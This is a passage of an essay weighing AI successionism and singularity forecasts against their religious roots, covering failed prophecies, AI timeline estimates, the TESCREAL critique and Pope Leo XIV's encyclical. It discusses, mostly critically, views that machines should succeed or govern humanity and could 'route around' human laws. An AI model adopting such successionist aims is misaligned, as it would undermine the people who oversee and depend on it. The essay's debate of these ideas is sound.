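One reply from defenders of human dignity is that people reached similar beliefs by other routes. The Stoics taught that all humans share in reason, and Buddhists teach compassion for every being that suffers. When people with different histories agree, that is some evidence that their beliefs are not just products of those histories. Successionists have less agreement of this kind to cite, since Butler, who reached the idea of machine successors independently of religion, wanted the machines destroyed.

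However, the agreement might have a different common cause in human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who cared about their own children and their own group, and it would have done so whether or not such partiality was right. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* mentions attempts to debunk "partialist" morality in this way, but questions whether evolutionary science can do so by itself. If people sometimes recognize good moral reasons, an explanation of their moral beliefs is incomplete without those reasons, just as an explanation of a good mathematician's beliefs is incomplete without the mathematical reasons for them. To explain away our loyalty to humans, a successionist would have to show that there were no good reasons for it.

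He would also have to protect his own impartial benevolence. Singer thinks it is safe because natural selection would not have favoured it. Kahane answers with the example of a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his backyard is nothing special, and that if he should count any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. Likewise, if evolution discredits our concern for those close to us, extending that concern to everyone, or to every possible machine, doesn't make it justified.

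A humanist can also reject an assumption behind debunking arguments, that there are facts about value independent of our attitudes which our beliefs can fail to match. Kahane points out that someone like Bernard Williams, who rejected that assumption, has no reason to be impressed by these arguments. In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams treats the idea that human beings have an absolute importance in the cosmos as dead or dying, and he thought we could be loyal to one another without it.

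This reply protects the humanist but weakens the case against successionism, a consequence Williams would have accepted. If human lives matter because they matter to us, a successionist who doesn't share the feeling hasn't made a mistake about the facts. Humans can still refuse to be replaced and try to stop him, but they can't tell him that human lives matter independently of what humans care about.

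The best reply is to ask whether a belief still depends on its original religious premise, instead of asking where the belief came from. We can ask this about both sides. A person can think that torturing a stranger is as bad as torturing a friend without thinking that God made either of them, since being tortured is much the same for both. It is much harder to believe that the universe has a will without supposing that the will belongs to somebody.

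Some humanist beliefs do badly on this test as well. Many people think that every human has a worth that cannot be traded against anything else, and that no other creature, however intelligent or sensitive, could have it. That made sense when people believed that only humans bore God's image. Without God, defenders of the belief need to say what sets humans apart, and if the answer is consciousness or reason, a machine might one day have it too.

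### Direction, inevitability, cosmic value and better lives

The claim that history has a direction is the most vulnerable of the successionists' premises, because it has the clearest religious influence, through Teilhard and Tipler, and the least evidence that it is true. Some lineages have become more complex, but most organisms are still bacteria. If the claim seems obviously right to someone who can't say why, Christian culture may well be the reason, and they should give the feeling little weight.

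Kulveit objects to this premise that claims to understand the arc of history deserve immediate suspicion because every genocidal ideology has made them. That is a good reason to watch what people use such claims to justify, but abolitionists and suffragists also often said that history was on their side.

The belief that AI succession is inevitable is partly a forecast, and the belief's origins hardly matter to whether the forecast is right. Sutton expects succession because he thinks nobody can stop everyone from building intelligent machines, a claim anyone can examine by looking at treaties, chip factories and the behaviour of rival governments. The psychological explanation is stronger here than the religious one. Kulveit quotes three founders of an AI startup who wrote that people can either speed up the AI revolution or leave it to somebody else to begin. People who are already speeding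 it up have an interest in believing this, so their confidence should not count as evidence, though their arguments may still be good.

Engineers who think succession is inevitable may also help bring it about. Srinivasan uses the term "worldmaking" for changing the world by changing how people describe it. If engineers come to believe in succession because of an old religious hope, and bring it about because they believe in it, their belief will turn out true. It still wouldn't have been justified when they started, and they could have made a different belief true.

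The premise of cosmic value is the hardest to support with reasons. Faggella asks people to judge humanity's future from the standpoint of the universe, and no observation could show that this is the right standpoint. It is unclear how to apply the worked example here, since nobody can say how the world would look if he were wrong. So the origins of the intuition matter a good deal. Its appeal may have a secular explanation, because astronomy makes people feel small. But judging human beings from outside the world was traditionally God's role, and Williams suspected that people who need humanity to be judged from a cosmic standpoint have not entirely left religion behind.

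Faggella can keep the less ambitious claim that consciousness matters regardless of what kind of physical system has it. Anyone who has had a toothache has a reason to think that pain is bad, and that reason doesn't seem to depend on what the being in pain is made of. Even a detailed religious history of compassion would do little to weaken that reason.

The premise that artificial minds could have better lives than ours is the hardest to attack through its origins, because it is a claim about minds and machines. Whether their better lives would justify our disappearance depends on Shiller's principle about future generations, which he supports with cases such as climate policy, where most of his critics share his judgement. A critic who traces that judgement to Christian benevolence would have to say the same of her own concern for people who will live through floods caused by climate change.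 A better objection is that the principle would also require poorer peoples to die out for the benefit of richer ones, which is a reason to reject it wherever it came from.

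## Whether failed prophecies are evidence against the singularity

A critic can doubt that the singularity will happen without appealing to where the idea came from. People have predicted an imminent end of the world for more than two thousand years, and every predicted date so far has passed without one. Unlike a debunking argument, this argument relies on the track record of similar predictions, much as an insurer relies on the accident records of similar drivers.

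### The argument from the track record

The argument runs:

1. Many people have predicted that the world they knew would soon end or be transformed.
2. Whenever they gave a date that has since passed, they were wrong.
3. The singularity is a prediction of the same kind.
4. So it will probably turn out to be wrong too.

This is reference-class reasoning, which means estimating how likely something is from how often similar things have happened, before looking at the details of the case. It often works better than thinking hard about the details. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished.

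The method works for students because the same person with the same habits writes each essay, but prophets have less in common with one another. William Miller, a farmer in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by 1844, and astrologers expected a great flood in 1524 because the planets were gathering in Pisces. Their techniques would have given the same dates whether or not the world was about to end, so it is no surprise that both predictions failed.

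The third premise is therefore the weak one. Geraci's comparison shows that the singularity resembles the apocalypse in content, but the record of failed prophecies is relevant only if people also arrive at the two predictions in similar ways. Someone who expects the singularity because history must have a climax is reasoning much as Miller did, so his failure is evidence against their prediction. It is little evidence against a prediction based on measurements of what machines can do, though that prediction may also be wrong.

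The record of failed prophecies also could not include a correct prediction that everyone would die, because nobody would be left to write it down. Survivors will therefore always find that such predictions have failed. This gives people who fear that AI will kill everyone a reply to the argument from failed prophecies, but it doesn't help Kurzweil, because his readers would be around to notice if he were right.

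### How the answer depends on the class

Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes is 1/(*n* + 2). If 200 predicted end dates have failed, the rule gives the next one a 1/202 chance of being right, or about 0.5 percent.

The singularity is also a technology forecast. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used past technological developments as reference classes for AI that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. He found serious problems with applying Laplace's rule to this question and adjusted the method. His central estimate was about an 8 percent chance of such AI by 2036.

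A third possible class is past changes in economic growth. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, the economist Hanson (1998) divides two million years of world output into eras of hunting, farming and industry. In each era, output multiplied by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than in the one before. World output now doubles roughly every 15 to 20 years, so another change of that size would cut the doubling time to about two months. Hanson says the pattern "weakly suggests" that such a change might come within a century.

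| Class | Record | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Religious end dates | Say 200 failures and no successes | About 0.5% for the next date |
| Technology forecasts | Mixed | About 8% by 2036 in Davidson's model, with a range of 1% to 18% |
| Changes in economic growth | Two great accelerations | Possibly a much faster economy within a century |

The rows concern slightly different events, since an economy could speed up without a superintelligence. Still, most of the difference between the rows comes from the choice of class, and the record doesn't show which class to choose. Two accelerations are also very few to generalize from. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* lists the objection that growth of 30 percent a year is far above anything on record, but also argues that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another acceleration.

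Perhaps the fairest reference class is earlier forecasts of the same event. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built before 2000. In 1993 Vinge expected people to be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, though he also said he would be surprised only if it came before 2005 or after 2030. If all three count as misses, Laplace's rule gives the next such forecast a one-in-five chance of being right. That is a reason for caution, but the chance is still forty times the figure for end dates.

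Sceptics have made mistakes too. The forecaster Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, argues that growth under competition always levels off. In 2005 he suggested that internet use would settle at about 72 percent, though he called the number notional. Fisher and Severini point out that the American figure is now about 92 percent. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI alongside Kurzweil's predictions.

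### *When Prophecy Fails*

Critics often add that believers will become more fervent when the predicted date passes. This idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. The messages warned of a flood on 21 December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue believers beforehand.

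Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, people who had avoided publicity now contacted newspapers and looked for converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy may find it easier to defend the prophecy than to admit the mistake, and each new convert is reassuring.

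The University of Michigan unsealed Festinger's papers in early 2025, according to an article on the history site Bunk. Kelly (2025) uses them in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* to argue that the book's main claims are false and that Festinger and his coauthors knew it. Martin's group had been looking for converts for months before the flood date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her two most important followers, sent out announcements of the flood in August and September and lost his job for preaching to students. The group broke up soon after the date passed.

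The researchers also influenced the events they were supposed to be observing. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out, and she fell into despair. She wrote the message about the reprieve only after he returned and declared that his doubts were gone.

Kelly is convincing about the interference and the earlier recruiting, but less so in claiming that Martin recanted. She told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. These remarks sound more like reinterpretations than confessions of error. Melton, a scholar of religion, had described such responses in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* in 1985. Kelly's stronger evidence is that 24 later volumes of Martin's teachings never defend the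 prophecy, though Martin continued to believe in messages from space.

Other researchers have mostly not found the burst of preaching that Festinger's theory predicts. A Pentecostal group studied in 1962 did not start recruiting, a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses preached less after their predictions failed. Melton nevertheless concluded that such groups usually survive. Kelly replied that surviving groups are easier to find than extinct ones. He added that of the five cases Melton cites, two fell apart at once, one lost many members, and one cannot be traced.

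If Kelly is right, critics shouldn't assume that a missed date would make singularitarians more fervent, because many of them might lose interest. How believers react to a failure has no bearing on whether the prediction will fail. Martin's later career suggests a different worry, that someone could quietly drop a date and keep the outlook that produced it.

### Changing the date

When Miller's first deadline passed in the spring of 1844, his followers settled on 22 October. AI forecasters change their dates too. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people around that year. By the end of 2025 the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was giving a date of about 2030. A critic will say that both groups kept their expectation after changing the date.

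The reply is that changing a date on new evidence is ordinary forecasting. A meteorologist who moves a forecast of rain from Tuesday to Wednesday because the front has slowed isn't making excuses. The fact that a predicted event hasn't happened yet is also evidence, and it should make a good forecaster a little less confident.

A prophet whose date has passed can only choose a later one, but the dates forecast for AI have sometimes moved closer. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047. This doesn't prove that they were responding to good evidence, because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and the excitement about it may have influenced them as well as what it showed about AI's abilities.

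Another difference is that most AI forecasters now give a range of dates with probabilities. This is more honest than giving a single date, but it means that no single year can prove a forecast wrong. Scoring many of a forecaster's predictions together is a way to test their accuracy.

### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has hardly changed his dates. Since 1999 he has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2005 he has predicted the singularity in 2045. The 2029 prediction is fairly easy to check, because in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000, to go to charity, that by then a machine would convince judges it was human in a demanding version of the Turing test. The 2045 prediction is much harder to check. Kurzweil wrote that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, but nobody has a unit for measuring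 that.

By Ray Kurzweil's own count, 86 percent of the predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 were correct or essentially correct. Independent assessors found them about evenly divided between right and wrong, which is still quite good for ten-year forecasts.

The predictions for 2019 did worse. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided them into 105 statements and recruited volunteers to judge them, and 34 sent in their verdicts. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results:

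| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

These figures probably understate Kurzweil's accuracy somewhat. All five of the statements that every assessor called false concerned lifelike projected images or simulated touch, so one mistake about virtual reality counted several times. Many of the predictions were also vague, and a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the report on the 2009 predictions, points out that charitable readers will call a vague prediction basically true while stricter readers will not. IEEE Spectrum made a similar complaint in the title *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*.

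Some of Kurzweil's errors may be in timing. In 1999 he predicted human-level AI by 2029. If he is usually ten years early, it should arrive in 2039, and if things take twice as long as he expects, it should arrive in 2059. He also tended to overlook the difference between what technology allows and what people choose to do. He expected most meetings and teaching to take place remotely by 2019. The technology was ready, but hardly anyone used it that way until the pandemic the following year.

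His record is therefore a reason to distrust his exact dates. It is weaker evidence about whether human-level AI will come at all, which other people now forecast using methods that don't depend on him.

### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

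Other forecasters expect faster change and rely heavily on one measurement. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks a system can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 60 minutes for a leading model released in early 2025 and more than five hours for one released that November. By spring 2026 it was at least 16 hours. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimated that it doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

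In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper says some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

A date like that can come from a rough calculation. Five doublings turn 16 hours into 512, or about three months of full-time work. If each doubling takes four months, starting in March 2026, the fifth is complete in November 2027. At the slower pace of 2019 to 2025, when each doubling took about seven months, it is complete in February 2029.

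The calculation assumes that the trend will continue, which no measurement can show. Fisher and Severini argue that this makes disagreements about the long-run future of AI philosophical. They cite evidence that research is getting harder, with productivity halving about every 13 years. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks of that length. A system that completes a task half the time is also not yet a dependable researcher.

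These are good objections, of the kind people make to a forecast about oil prices. Anyone who doubts the forecast for 2028 can look at the test results in 2027 to see whether the doubling has slowed. Miller's followers in 1843 had no similar way to check his prediction of the Second Coming before the day arrived.

### What the forecasts leave open

Success at long software tasks, or on any other AI benchmark, doesn't show that a copied brain would be the same person. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.5 chance of superintelligence this century. She gives brain scanning good enough for uploading a 0.4 chance if superintelligence arrives and no chance otherwise. She also thinks there is a 0.2 chance that an upload would be the same person. Her probability of surviving by being uploaded is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.04. If she becomes certain that superintelligence is coming, it rises to 0.08.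 Even if she also becomes certain that the scanning will be good enough, it can't rise above 0.2 unless she changes her mind about personal identity.

Reference classes don't settle the matter of uploading either. Uploading belongs with promises of eternal life, which no one has been able to confirm, but also with techniques such as defibrillation, which revive people from conditions that doctors once considered irreversible.

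The gap is wider for successionism, because it is a claim about what would be good. Faster progress makes the question more urgent but doesn't make any answer more likely to be right. A missed date wouldn't refute successionism either. Shiller's argument doesn't depend on a date, so it would be no better or worse if 2045 passed without a singularity.

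## What critics and theologians use the comparison for

Many people who compare the singularity with religion care little about whether it will happen when predicted. Political critics want to know whom the belief serves. Theologians, who have an eschatology of their own, object to where transhumanists have put their hope rather than to their having an eschatology. A few transhumanists are religious and think the likeness counts in favor of both transhumanism and religion. Evidence that would settle the matter for one of these groups can be irrelevant to another.

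### The TESCREAL bundle

The best-known political version comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they consider connected:

- transhumanism;
- extropianism, an especially optimistic transhumanism from around 1990;
- singularitarianism;
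- modern cosmism, the hope that intelligence will spread through the universe and remake it;
- rationalism, meaning the community around the forum LessWrong;
- effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money;
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres ask why companies want to build artificial general intelligence instead of systems for particular jobs. In their 2024 paper, introduced by DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the values behind this goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They also argue that a system with no defined job is inherently unsafe.

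Their political argument doesn't depend on their claim about eugenics. If someone thinks AI could bring utopia or end the human race, almost any harm done in getting it right looks small. A biased hiring program, or a data centre that drains a town's water supply, seems to matter little compared with trillions of future lives. The people who run AI companies benefit from this reasoning, whether or not they believe it.

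The evidence that the movements have influence is mixed. DAIR directs readers to a report on a $665 million gift from a cryptocurrency tycoon to the Future of Life Institute, but the institute was campaigning for strict safety rules that AI companies would have had to obey. Torres (2023) reports in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Marc Andreessen once described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, but he may have been teasing Gebru and Torres, who had coined the word as a criticism.

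Defenders reply that the bundle groups together people who disagree. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Ozy Brennan objected in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, that Gebru and Torres treat the seven ideologies as one monolithic movement. James Hughes, the transhumanist sociologist, and Eli Sennesh called the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies.

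Disagreement alone doesn't refute Gebru and Torres, who say only that the movements overlap and share founders. Historians still find it useful to talk about Protestantism after five hundred years of disagreement among Protestants. But the disagreements matter for a political argument, because some members of the bundle want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and others want governments to forbid it. If the bundle explains both a donation for stricter rules and Andreessen's opposition to them, it doesn't help much in predicting how its members will use their influence.

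Religious influence on a view doesn't show that the view is wrong either. William Wilberforce's evangelical faith influenced the British Parliament's decision to abolish the slave trade, and nobody takes this as evidence against his views on slavery. Gebru and Torres can accept this point without much damage to their argument, because they have separate objections to the beliefs and even a true belief can serve people in power.

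### Torres on human extinction

In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres argues that Silicon Valley has become a second "Armageddon Lobby", with a secular eschatology in place of the Christian one. Some scholars use that name for American Christians whose beliefs about the end times affect US policy in the Middle East. The comparison probably understates Silicon Valley's power, because the Christian lobby has to persuade a government to act, whereas Elon Musk can tell his own company what to build.

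Torres separates a descriptive claim, that the future will be digital whether we like it or not, from a normative one, that we should help to bring this about. Torres says that just about everyone in Silicon Valley believes the first and that many people there believe the second. The distinction is a good one, but not all of the evidence supports Torres's argument.

Musk expects biological minds to eventually make up less than 1 percent of all intelligence. But in the same interview he said biological intelligence could serve as a "backstop" in case the machines prove fragile, an odd and unflattering role for humanity that would still require keeping humans around.

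Page, Sutton and Faggella fit the normative claim much better. Faggella defines a worthy successor as one so capable and valuable that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity) control the government". This definition is about who governs, and humans could survive under such a successor.

Yudkowsky is the most surprising name on Torres's list, because he now wants nobody to build superintelligence in the near future. In a podcast interview, he considered a hypothetical in which sacrificing all of humanity was the only way, and a reliable one, to create godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun. He said he would "ultimately make that trade-off", but added that we do not face it. Torres infers that he would apparently have no problem pressing a button that caused our extinction. That inference goes too far, since someone who would lose a leg if it were the only way to save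 a child would still mind losing the leg. The remark does show that he doesn't value the human species above everything else, but on policy he is campaigning against the machines that Torres fears.

Even so, Sam Altman has cited Yudkowsky as a major reason for his own interest in superintelligence. This is some of the better evidence of influence in Torres's essay because it connects a specific thinker to the head of a company. But the influence worked against what Yudkowsky now wants, so it doesn't show that Altman is carrying out a shared plan.

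Torres also quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he often hears people in AI argue that it would be good to wipe out humanity. At a lunch in Palo Alto, some young AI scientists told him that they would never have a "bio baby", because parents commit themselves to their child when they should be committed to the AI of the future. Lanier knows the industry from the inside and dislikes the view, so he has no obvious reason to promote it. His account fits what Samuel heard at Faggella's symposium, but neither of them can say whether such people make decisions at a company.

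Torres concludes that these ideologies are as serious a threat as nuclear war. For that to be true, they would have to add substantially to the danger that money and competition already create. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion, and that much money can be reason enough to build AI, even for an investor with no interest in humanity's cosmic future.

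### Becker, Kirsch and a defender's reply

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained as a physicist, criticizes many of the same people in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that technology "can't heal the world" because most of humanity's greatest problems are social, and more energy or intelligence isn't likely to solve them. If he is right, billionaires who promise to save the world with machines are asking for money and trust on false grounds. He calls the writers who supply these promises "kept futurists".

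The astronomer Milan Ćirković, whose survey of physical eschatology dealt with Tipler, reviewed Becker's book together with an earlier one by the critic Adam Kirsch. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) answers the remark about kept futurists by pointing out that Becker himself had a grant from a billionaire's foundation. The point is fair, because if Becker can reply that a grant shows only that a donor liked the project, not that the author wrote what the donor wanted to hear, the futurists can say the same.

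Ćirković's main logical objection is less successful. He says Becker contradicts himself by calling superintelligence an impossible fantasy while demanding heavy regulation to stop companies from developing it. But trying to build something impossible can still do a lot of harm. A government would be right to stop a company from spending pensioners' savings on a perpetual motion machine, even though nobody can build one. Becker's two claims would conflict only if he wanted the rules in order to prevent a superintelligence from taking over.

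Becker is weaker on what should replace the future he rejects. He asks, "If not an immortal future in space, then what?" and admits he doesn't know. Ćirković treats this as a sign of bankruptcy, which is unfair, because one can recognize a bad plan without having a better one. But the lack of an answer leaves Becker with less to say to readers who agree that billionaires shouldn't decide humanity's future and want to know who should.

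In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), Kirsch compares transhumanists with antihumanists, who see the damage people do to the planet as a reason for humanity to shrink or disappear. He thinks both groups look forward to "a world without us", and he warns that they could join forces against people who still value humanity as it is.

Ćirković denies that the two groups have much in common. He says most living transhumanists don't think the extinction of ordinary humans is necessary, unavoidable or desirable. He offers no survey, but his claim fits the difference between transhumanism and successionism. He adds that a more advanced form of life needn't wipe out the older ones. Bacteria flourished after more complex cells evolved, and birds spread and diversified alongside mammals.

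These examples show that something more advanced doesn't necessarily end what came before, but they offer little comfort. Neanderthals died out within several thousand years of modern humans' spread through Europe, and an AI that competed with us for land and electricity would be more like a rival human species than like a bird. People who hope to survive also usually want more than to persist in large numbers, as bacteria have.

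Ćirković weakens his own case against Kirsch by approvingly quoting Robin Hanson, who says that future human-level AIs will literally be our descendants, and that natural selection doesn't support favouring our own generation over later ones. This is close to Moravec's argument about children and has the same problems. Ćirković also writes that a world without creatures shaped like us could still be a world with our values. Kirsch would reply that this is exactly what he meant by a world without us. Much of their disagreement is about whether "us" means a species or a set of values, which also divides Altman's critics from his defenders.

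In a footnote, Ćirković objects that Kirsch presents Paul's promise that "we shall be changed" only as traditional eschatology and leaves out its place among the cultural roots of transhumanism. Ćirković, a leading defender of transhumanism, evidently doesn't think that a religious root discredits the movement.

He is less generous when explaining other people's beliefs. He suggests that Becker writes propaganda because something terrified him, and that Becker is stoking jealousy of Silicon Valley's success. These explanations, like those that critics offer for transhumanism, do not address the other side's arguments.

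### A guidepost instead of a gotcha

Scholars of religion have also been uncomfortable with the accusation. Suzanne van Geuns, who compared the AI industry with eugenics in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age*, notes that when Torres calls belief in AI a secular religion, Torres is accusing the believers of being religious while claiming to follow logic and science. She thinks scholars who try to rescue people they see as dupes usually obscure more than they reveal. For her, the phrase is "not a gotcha but a guidepost" to where people have begun to expect miracles.

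Van Geuns still finds a political problem here. She reads Dario Amodei as predicting that "human factors" such as bureaucracy and law will slow AI down at first, but that intelligence will later "route around" nearly all of them. Citizens might ask who agreed to that, since laws give people who don't own an AI company a say in what it does. Van Geuns can raise this problem without deciding whether Amodei is religious.

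She also mentions that Torres grew up among Evangelicals who expected the apocalypse, became a New Atheist, and then joined and left the movement for advanced AI. This background may help explain why Torres notices the Christian parallels, but it doesn't count against them, just as Kurzweil's Unitarian childhood doesn't count against his forecasts.

J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen, who introduce the same series of essays in The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, argue that religious talk about technology hides what the technology is made of. People picture their data floating in a "cloud" and forget the mines, cooling systems and undersea cables, as well as workers such as the Bangladeshis who watch online videos all day to label them toxic or safe. Scott and Klassen also argue that when executives say AI is coming and resistance is futile, they make their own decisions look like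 fate. They call this kind of determinism a "genius marketing tool".

The point about fate is strong. It matches what the lab employee told Teslo, and it would hold even if no executive had ever read scripture. Scott and Klassen add that resistance may really be futile, but that the problem would then be social and political rather than technological.

The two essays give much less support for a related claim, that worrying about a future "robot God" diverts people from problems such as corporate power. It might, but fear of superintelligence might also make people keener to regulate the companies. One could test this by showing people a warning about extinction and then asking how much they care about labour conditions or monopolies. Neither essay contains such evidence or names a law or corporate decision that the belief changed. Ali's suggestion that such talk protects white dominance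 also lacks this kind of evidence.

### The charge of counterfeit

A Christian theologian can't use the word "eschatology" as an insult without giving up the resurrection too. The charge has to be that uploading is a counterfeit, and people only forge money where real money exists. The argument goes like this:

1. The hope for life beyond death and a world put right is legitimate.
2. God has promised to fulfil this hope and is able to.
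3. Machines can't fulfil it, or can give only something that looks like it.
4. So people who place the hope in machines have put it in the wrong place.

Religious hope can be misplaced in two ways. One is idolatry, which here means treating a machine as God. Levandowski's church, which planned to worship an AI, is open to that charge. The other is wanting the right thing, such as eternal life, but trying to seize it when it can only be a gift. Herzfeld's complaint that uploaders want to achieve immortality for themselves is of this second kind.

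Horgan makes the usual secular argument that the singularity's resemblance to religion makes it less credible. Herzfeld reverses this argument, objecting that the singularity isn't religious enough because it keeps religion's promise but leaves out the God who could fulfill it.

### *Magnifica humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV made the most prominent recent use of the counterfeit charge in his first encyclical, a letter that sets out Catholic teaching. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. LaPresse (2026) reported that the new encyclical was published on 25 May. Leo XIV presented it himself, which popes don't normally do. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat beside him and said the company needed "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

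While praising the pope, Olah also conceded a point to the political critics. If an AI company needs outsiders who are immune to its incentives, then those incentives can presumably sway the people inside it.

Leo writes that humanity has a splendour which no machine will ever be able to replace. He seems to be making a claim about human worth, not predicting that machines will never do everything people do, because he says that God gave us this humanity and revealed it fully in Christ. On this reading, human worth doesn't depend on being better at anything, so no test result could refute him. Successionists such as Shiller would still ask what we should think of a machine that could suffer or be happy. Leo's claim doesn't settle that by itself, because humans could be irreplaceable and a conscious machine could matter too.

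According to Palladium, Leo responds to transhumanist hopes by counseling humility and warning against seeking transcendence through earthly means instead of faith. The warning recalls the serpent's promise to Eve that she and Adam would be as gods. Palladium contrasts Leo's view with the humanism of Silicon Valley, which admires striving, and gives the example of Amodei, who hopes that AI will speed up medicine until most people now alive can live as long as they want.

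It isn't obvious that the warning applies to Amodei. Medicine is an earthly means, and Catholics run hospitals all over the world. A theologian could answer that a doctor only postpones death, and that someone who lived for a thousand years would still die and still need forgiveness. But then longer life doesn't compete with salvation, and people can want it without putting their faith in the wrong place. Amodei says there is no guarantee that longer life is biologically possible, which sounds more like a research proposal than a creed. The warning fits Kurzweil much better, because he expects intelligence to become something close to God.

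Catholics also can't object to the goal of sharing in God's nature, because the New Testament promises it and the Church teaches it. They can object only to how people pursue it. For Leo, the serpent offered a counterfeit of something God intends to give.

Leo's practical advice depends less on theology than his diagnosis does, and Torres could agree with most of it. Bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick reports in The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* that Leo considers AI neither inherently evil nor morally neutral. Leo calls for regulation, and for open intellectual property to keep a very small and very rich group from holding all the power.

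Kaebnick is interested in a reply to the encyclical from AGI House, a shared home for AI developers who hope they are near the start of a new age. One of its founders told a reporter that AI "displaces God" and is at least "something analogous to the Second Coming". Kaebnick asks whether anyone could regulate such a thing, and he adapts Plato's puzzle about whether things are good because God chooses them or God chooses them because they are good. Believers often answer that this is a false question, since God and goodness are inseparable. Kaebnick points out that nobody can say this about AI, because we can easily imagine an AI choosing something terrible, and its choice wouldn't make that thing good.

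He concludes that we should try to steer AI towards what is good whether or not it turns out to be godlike. He also separates the claim that AI can't be stopped from the claim that it will be wonderful.

The great advantage of this argument is that an atheist can accept all of it. That also suggests that the charge of idolatry adds little to the case for regulation. Blind trust in AI is dangerous because the AI may be bad or mistaken, which would be just as true if there were no God for it to displace. A theologian would add that idolatry is wrong because worship belongs to God, but only believers can accept that reason.

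Some religious writers combine the theological charge with the political one. In The Christian Century's *The price of AI's techno-religious promises*, Colton Bernasol argues that the promises demand a sacrifice, and that workers are among those sacrificed. At a lecture on AI at an American seminary, he writes, someone in the audience said that AI lets everybody become a manager. Bernasol heard religion, technology and capitalism merging in that remark, and he cites Max Weber's argument that capitalism needed a Puritan attitude toward work. The audience member may only have been pleased at the thought of some help, but the word "sacrifice" raises a good question about whether the people who make the sacrifices are the ones who expect the benefits.

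### Mormon transhumanists

Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association agree with Geraci that transhumanist hopes look a lot like religious ones, and they welcome the resemblance. Cannon (2015), in *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?*, writes that transhumanism has some religious origins and sometimes functions as a religion. Wójtowicz (2025), in *Lincoln Cannon’s Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, also finds religion strongly present in the movement's origins and names Teilhard as one of its forerunners.

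The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists becoming compassionate creators in the image of God among the religious goals that technology can serve. In a 2019 text reproduced in LittleSis' *Mormon Transhumanist Association*, the association says that Mormons and transhumanists both see people as material beings who follow natural laws. It says both also expect knowledge to grow quickly, bodies and surroundings to change fundamentally and soon, and people to eventually transcend their present limits.

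Cannon goes further and argues that Mormons have a duty to be transhumanists. The Good Men Project's *If you’re a Mormon, you should be a transhumanist* gives his premises:

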